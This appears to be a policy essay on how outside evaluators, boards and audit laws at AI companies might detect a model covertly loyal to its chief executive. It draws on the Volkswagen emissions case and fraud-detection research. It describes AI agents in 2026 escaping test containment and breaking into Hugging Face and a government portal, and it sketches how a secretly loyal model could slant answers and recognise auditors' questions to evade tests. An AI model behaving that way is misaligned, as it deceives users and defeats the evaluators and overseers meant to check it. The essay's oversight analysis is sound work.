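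In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Talks over the terms were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as October 5 both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

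On October 15 Anthropic announced that six people from METR had received company computers, office space and internal access similar to that of its own risk teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the hidden text.

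OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

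| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Auditor under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays | METR, under Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | Unclear | Unspecified |
| Who receives the findings | The public, after redactions | Mostly the public, after redactions; Goodfire's go first to OpenAI's researchers | An independent board committee |
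| Is training in scope? | Yes | Selected runs, models and data | Yes, mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks |
| Does it bind the company? | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No |

What the evaluators test for may matter more than any of these terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will assess whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". A secretly loyal model that the chief executive ordered does what its developer intends, so it could pass Apollo's tests without deceiving the evaluators. An evaluator searching the training data for signs of subversion might still find the secret loyalty, but only within the agreed scope. METR's sample would not include a slant that OpenAI added through a small update outside its largest run.

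Employees can also bring information to the evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. An engineer could therefore mention a strange dataset informally, and METR could investigate it. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which for someone reporting an executive amounts to telling the executive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

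Employees at OpenAI may already hesitate to speak up. In October the company fired three safety researchers. A spokesperson said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a public letter from the three and OpenAI's reply in an internal memo and a public statement. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but a cautious engineer might stay quiet without knowing.

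Anthropic compares its arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where government examiners have permanent desks. But bank examiners are more independent, because a bank doesn't select them, can't remove them, and must by law give them the records they ask for. Banks do pay fees that support their supervisors, so who pays evaluators may matter less than who appoints them. Both matter with Accenture, Anthropic's other main evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

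METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to an independent check. METR has broad access and could announce any restriction Anthropic placed on that access after an awkward question. But the published terms do not specify which director or trustee would hear first if METR found that Claude was secretly loyal to Amodei.

### The White House accord and state audit laws

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, addresses who reports to the board. President Trump signed it with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises internal controls over its models during training and deployment, a team to test those controls, and an external auditor or evaluator to assess them. Each also promises an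 independent board committee that receives reports from the people doing this work and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

This is close to the design of a financial audit, and a committee that followed it would hear from the auditor directly rather than through the chief executive. But the one-page text omits several features that make financial audits effective. It doesn't require the committee to appoint the auditor, so management can. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord's examples of what to monitor are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and hacking by models. A company could also apply the controls to secret loyalties, but the accord doesn't require it to.

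Nobody can enforce the promise, because the accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. At SpaceX and Meta, the chief executive can also vote out the directors who would sit on the committee, however independent they are in other respects.

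State law could require outside audits even at a company that doesn't want them. Illinois's SB 315 is an attempt to do this for large AI developers. How much such a law would help against a covert order depends on what the auditor must check. An audit against a company's published safety framework would probably miss the slanted lawsuit answers, because those frameworks deal with weapons and cyberattacks. If the law also lets management choose the auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason not to look further.

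California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also accept reports of auditor misconduct. That could discourage auditors from signing whatever a client wants. The bill would not require developers to hire an auditor, open their training data or send the findings to their boards. Some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. These audits would test whether outsiders or the models themselves could get past the company's defenses, which is a separate issue from whom the model serves.

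### When directors learned of the 2026 incidents

The attacks by AI agents in 2026 can show how quickly bad news reaches a board when staff already know it. Nobody at the companies wanted the attacks, so they did not result from covert orders.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed by May 26 that models under test had reached the open internet, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", Not For Private Gain reports. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By July 27, a spokesperson was saying that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, according to Shah's *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (2026). This statement, two months after the first warning sign,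 is the earliest public evidence that the committee knew. The committee may have known sooner, since neither it nor OpenAI has published when it first heard.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible. The passage Marcus reproduces doesn't mention any directors. If the emails went only to executives, the executives whose decision the employees were questioning also decided whether the board would hear about the warning.

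OpenAI learned in August that its agents had broken into an Australian government portal in June, and told the government on September 10. No public document shows when OpenAI's directors learned of the intrusion, or whether they knew before the government did.

Even a state with subpoena power says it has had trouble getting answers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, alleging at least 80 incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the allegations. A subpoena is the strongest kind of request, but the company still searches its own files and decides what to hand over,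 at least until a judge intervenes.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days of discovering them, but sets no deadline for telling the board. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents to the public, and its report on the Hugging Face attack includes a plan to centralize its incident response. A board could go further by requiring staff to notify a named committee directly within, for example, 72 hours, and by keeping a dated log of every notice. The log would show afterward whether directors had been told and failed to act or had never been told, though it would not reveal an order that nobody reported.

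## Concealed misconduct at other companies: what the studies show

Researchers have studied several hundred companies accused of deceiving investors. They also have the case of Volkswagen, which built cars that ran cleanly only during tests. They have no dataset of covert orders at AI companies.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that recognized a laboratory emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A secretly loyal model could deceive auditors in the same way by recognizing their questions and answering only those fairly.

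In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. According to the statement of facts it accepted, employees decided in 2006 to use software to cheat emissions tests when they realized that their new diesel engine could not meet upcoming US emissions limits. Some engineers objected that autumn. Their objection reached a more senior manager who had the authority to stop the project, but the manager decided to continue and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

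The secret lasted about nine years. If 20 people had known and each had independently had a 2% chance per year of talking, the chance of it lasting that long would have been less than 3%. German prosecutors later investigated dozens of people, so it seems unlikely that those who knew decided independently whether to talk.

Courts have established that engineers and some senior managers at Volkswagen knew about the cheating. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, admitted in 2023 that he had let sales continue after he realized that some diesels might have been manipulated. American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until September 2015, with conspiring to conceal the cheating. They allege that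 subordinates told him about it before the public knew. He denies wrongdoing, and his German trial stopped within weeks of opening in 2024 because of his health.

Evidence about the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives, is thinner. Press reports in 2017 said Ferdinand Piëch, the board's former chairman, had told prosecutors he heard a warning in early 2015 and passed it on to other directors. Those directors denied it.

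Outsiders found the problem by measuring cars in ordinary use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars carrying measuring equipment. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met the limit. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year. In August 2015, according to the statement of facts, an employee told California officials about the software against his supervisors' instructions.

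The engineers had a clean car, the BMW, for comparison and a legal limit to measure against. No law sets such a limit for bias in an assistant's answers.

### Did Volkswagen's ownership contribute?

Volkswagen had several powerful owners. The equity stakes in the table come from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), and the votes are those Volkswagen reported for the end of 2014. Equity and votes differ because Volkswagen also has non-voting preferred shares.

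| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Porsche and Piëch families | 31.5% | About 51% |
| Qatar | 15.4% | 17% |
| State of Lower Saxony | 12.4% | 20% |

Lower Saxony's 20% stake in Volkswagen was enough to block major shareholder decisions, a right that openDemocracy traces to a special law on the company. Under co-determination, the German system of employee representation on boards, employees held ten of the supervisory board's 20 seats. The state appointed two of the other ten, so together they had a majority.

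Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015), in *The Bug At Volkswagen*, accept that company-wide misconduct was the primary cause of the scandal but argue that the board's composition, combined with co-determination, produced the culture that allowed it. One possible explanation is that directors had other priorities, since employees and a state government both want to protect local jobs. Their representatives may question management closely about closing a factory but hardly at all about how a diesel passes an American emissions test.

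An episode five months before the scandal shows how these groups could protect a chief executive. Piëch, whose family was part of the controlling bloc, tried to force Winterkorn out in April 2015 over the company's performance. The board's steering committee did not support him, and he resigned. Hartwich (2015), in *Germany’s corporate governance problem*, attributes Piëch's defeat to Volkswagen's ownership structure and co-determination. The episode supports part of the argument by Elson and colleagues, since even a dominant shareholder's representative could not remove the chief executive. It doesn't show that the directors who backed Winterkorn knew about the software.

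ECGI's *Did the German stakeholder model fail in Wirecard and Volkswagen* puts less weight on the board. It blames expansion at all costs, a hierarchical culture and a tightly knit group of shareholders, and says the German model in general probably had little to do with the misconduct. Weak regulation also contributed, because European regulators approved cars using laboratory tests that manufacturers could anticipate.

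Similar allegations against differently owned companies are the best reason to doubt that Volkswagen's structure was essential. Daimler, which had co-determination but no controlling shareholder, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that its diesels contained illegal software. Cummins, an American engine maker with dispersed shareholders and no employee directors, agreed in 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty over similar claims. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. Volkswagen's structure may have made objections easier to ignore, but engineers under pressure to pass a test can apparently be tempted to cheat even at companies without a controlling family.

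Elson and colleagues' argument still matters for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose directors answer to a trust or a nonprofit. Directors who care about something besides profit will not necessarily check whether a product deceives its users.

### Finance chiefs under pressure

An ordinary company's chief financial officer is in a similar position to an AI company's head of post-training. Each controls technical work that the chief executive might want to falsify, and the chief executive can usually have either replaced.

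Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, asked whether finance chiefs falsify accounts for their own gain or under pressure from above. They studied accounting manipulations disclosed between 1982 and 2005. According to the Foster School of Business' *Who Cooks the Books?*, the researchers compared 676 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused with companies it had not.

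Finance chiefs at the accused companies had incentives from shares and options that were not significantly different from those of other finance chiefs, which suggests that they did not act for their own gain. The chief executives of the accused companies did have stronger incentives than their counterparts, and more power. According to Going Concern's *Pressure from CEOs More Likely to Lead CFO Shenanigans Than Monetary Gain*, they were more often founders and board chairs. In its documents, the commission also described chief executives as the organizers more often than finance chiefs.

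In the three years before the alleged accounting manipulation began, the accused companies replaced their finance chiefs significantly more often than other companies did. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some finance chiefs lost their jobs for refusing to take part. If so, their refusals delayed the fraud until the chief executive found someone who would comply. But finance chiefs also leave troubled companies, which have more reason to falsify their accounts, so the departures alone don't prove that anyone refused.

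The study has other limits. It assumes that finance chiefs knew about the manipulations, and some of the comparison companies may have committed undetected fraud. It also covers only the most serious cases. Milder distortion of earnings is much more common, and according to Florackis and Sainani (2020), pressure from powerful chief executives is widely considered one of its main causes.

Feng and colleagues recommend that boards or audit committees be more involved in evaluating, hiring and retaining finance chiefs. Shevlin, one of the researchers, adds that some finance chiefs report directly to the audit committee. An AI company could similarly require a board committee's consent before anyone dismisses the head of post-training. That requirement would help less where the chief executive can replace the committee, as at SpaceX and Meta.

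### Chief executives who choose their colleagues

A chief executive who appoints the other senior people may not need to pressure them. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more likely, and detection less likely, when chief executives had ties to executives and directors they had appointed. These ties also made it easier to coordinate and conceal a fraud.

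The ties protected chief executives even after a fraud was discovered. In an earlier version of the study, which covered listed companies from 1996 to 2006, chief executives who had appointed all four of the other top executives were 30% less likely to be dismissed after a fraud came to light than those who had appointed none, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2013).

Ties from earlier jobs or education had no significant effect, so who appointed whom seems to matter more. This is mildly reassuring about a company like Anthropic, where the chief executive does not choose most of the directors. But the finding provides little evidence about the effect of the much closer ties among its seven co-founders.

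The results are less certain than the 30% figure may suggest. A chief executive who intends to cheat may choose compliant colleagues for that purpose. Researchers cannot observe undetected frauds, so they need a statistical model to separate the chance of committing fraud from the chance of getting caught, and their results depend partly on the model's assumptions. An early draft, Khanna and Kim (2011), reported that standard monitoring did not seem to reduce the harm. If that is right, adding a few independent directors would do little to prevent misconduct by a management team that owes its jobs to one person.

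### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the process that exposed it. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower.

Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, and people outside the companies' formal governance revealed the other 152.

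| Who revealed the fraud | Portion of the 152 cases |
|---|---:|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists and other media | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The vast majority of the 64 internal cases followed a change of managers or a financial crisis, so they are weak evidence that boards are good at detecting misconduct. A new chief executive has little reason to protect a predecessor's secret, but if a company's founder never leaves, there is no successor to reveal it.

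The numbers may also understate what boards do. If a board stops a fraud before the public hears of it, the case never enters the sample. Dyck and colleagues therefore decline to judge how effective internal controls are. Their evidence better shows who finds a fraud once those controls have failed.

Analysts, short sellers and auditors revealed nearly 40% of the external cases. They work largely from financial information, which would rarely reveal a slanted assistant. Employees, journalists, customers and competitors could still find the slant, and together they revealed about a third of the external cases.

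Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, which gives them an advantage in exposing it, but they often face retaliation when they do. Among those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under duress or lost significant responsibilities. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections encouraged more employees to come forward. Employees revealed 18% of external cases before the act and 13% after it, although the later figure represents only five cases.

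Paying employees to report fraud appears to work better. In healthcare, people who expose fraud against the government can often claim 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the external cases in that industry, compared with 14% in others. The comparison depends on only seven healthcare employees, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for some other features of the industries. Since 2010, the SEC has also been able to pay for information that leads to penalties above $1 million.

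California's SB 53 protects some AI employees from retaliation but doesn't offer them a reward for reporting misconduct. An engineer might qualify for a reward under other laws if a model's secret loyalty had led the company to deceive investors or a government customer. If the model's slant harmed only ordinary users, the engineer would probably have to risk reporting it with no prospect of a reward.

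### How much fraud stays hidden

Studies of exposed frauds can't show how many others remain secret. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. After Enron's fraud emerged in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for other scandals.

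The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups had cheated equally often, and if the extra scrutiny exposed everything at Andersen's clients, then

detection rate = portion caught among other companies / portion caught among Andersen's clients.

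For example, if investigators found misconduct at 6% of Andersen's clients and 2% of the other companies, the normal detection rate would be one third. The best estimate from the actual data was also one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. That estimate combines accounting restatements with frauds that auditors detected, and auditors detected only 21 frauds. The other two measures gave detection rates of about one half.

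The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct in the years before Andersen's collapse and found no sign that its clients were worse, despite the firm's reputation. This supports the assumption that both groups cheated equally often. The difference in accounting restatements also disappeared between 2004 and 2006, as it should have if unusual scrutiny had caused it. The researchers also assume that this scrutiny exposed all fraud. It surely missed some, which would make the true detection rate even lower than their estimate.

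The researchers also estimate that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. We can't infer from this that one AI company in ten has a secretly loyal model, since accounting fraud and covert model behavior have different motives and require different work. The detection rate is more informative. About two thirds of the frauds went undetected even though outside auditors examined all these companies' accounts every year, and covert orders have no comparable annual check.

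### Evidence from dual-class companies

None of the fraud studies above tests whether high-vote shares make misconduct more likely. The closest evidence is about private benefits of control, which are gains that the people in charge take at other shareholders' expense. Using an AI assistant to promote the owner's other businesses would be an example.

In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied American dual-class companies with different gaps between insiders' votes and their economic stake. Where the gap was wider, chief executives were paid more and managers more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Outside investors also valued a dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. Meta's founder has a wider gap between his votes and his economic stake than SpaceX's founder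 does, so by this measure he should worry investors more.

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found a compatible result in *Extreme Governance* (2010). Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake and less when insiders had more votes. The estimates were similar but statistically weaker when the researchers used a method designed to separate cause from correlation.

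High pay and bad acquisitions are usually visible, however, so these results don't show that dual-class companies hide more. Research on the quality of the information they report is more relevant. Jennifer Francis, Katherine Schipper and Linda Vincent found in 2005 that the earnings of dual-class companies were generally less informative to investors than those of other companies. In a 2017 study of dual-class companies in 20 countries, Hyun Hong, Jeong-Bon Kim and Michael Welker found that share prices were more likely to crash where the gap between votes and ownership was larger. A crash can mean that managers had been holding back bad news, though it can have other causes.

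Some studies find no harm, or even a benefit. Dechun Wang reported in 2006 that founding-family ownership at large American companies was associated with better-quality earnings reports. Many of those families held ordinary shares, so the result is more about concentrated ownership than high-vote shares. Bradford Jordan, Soohyung Kim and Mark Liu found in 2016 that a dual-class structure raised the market value of fast-growing companies. The big AI developers fit that description better than the average company in the older samples does.

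All these comparisons are hard to interpret because companies with a controlling founder tend to be younger, grow faster and depend more on one person's ability, and any of these could affect both their value and their reporting. Researchers can adjust for company size or industry, but not easily for a founder's character. The studies give some reason to expect controlling holders to take private benefits, but little basis for predicting whether a particular holder would order a model to deceive its users.

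### What does not carry over to AI companies

Accounting fraud often becomes harder to hide with time. An executive who reports $50 million in false revenue this year has to explain the missing cash next year, and may need a larger lie to do so. If a company's AI model slants its answers about a lawsuit, that leaves no gap in the accounts to explain, and the company could keep the slant for years or remove it in an afternoon.

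An investor cannot inspect a company's bank statements, but anyone can ask a public AI assistant the same question a thousand times and compare the answers with those of its rivals. It is harder to know what to ask. The engineers in West Virginia measured nitrogen oxides because the law already limited them, not because they set out to expose a fraud. By contrast, only a few researchers have measured how assistants treat their own makers' controversies.
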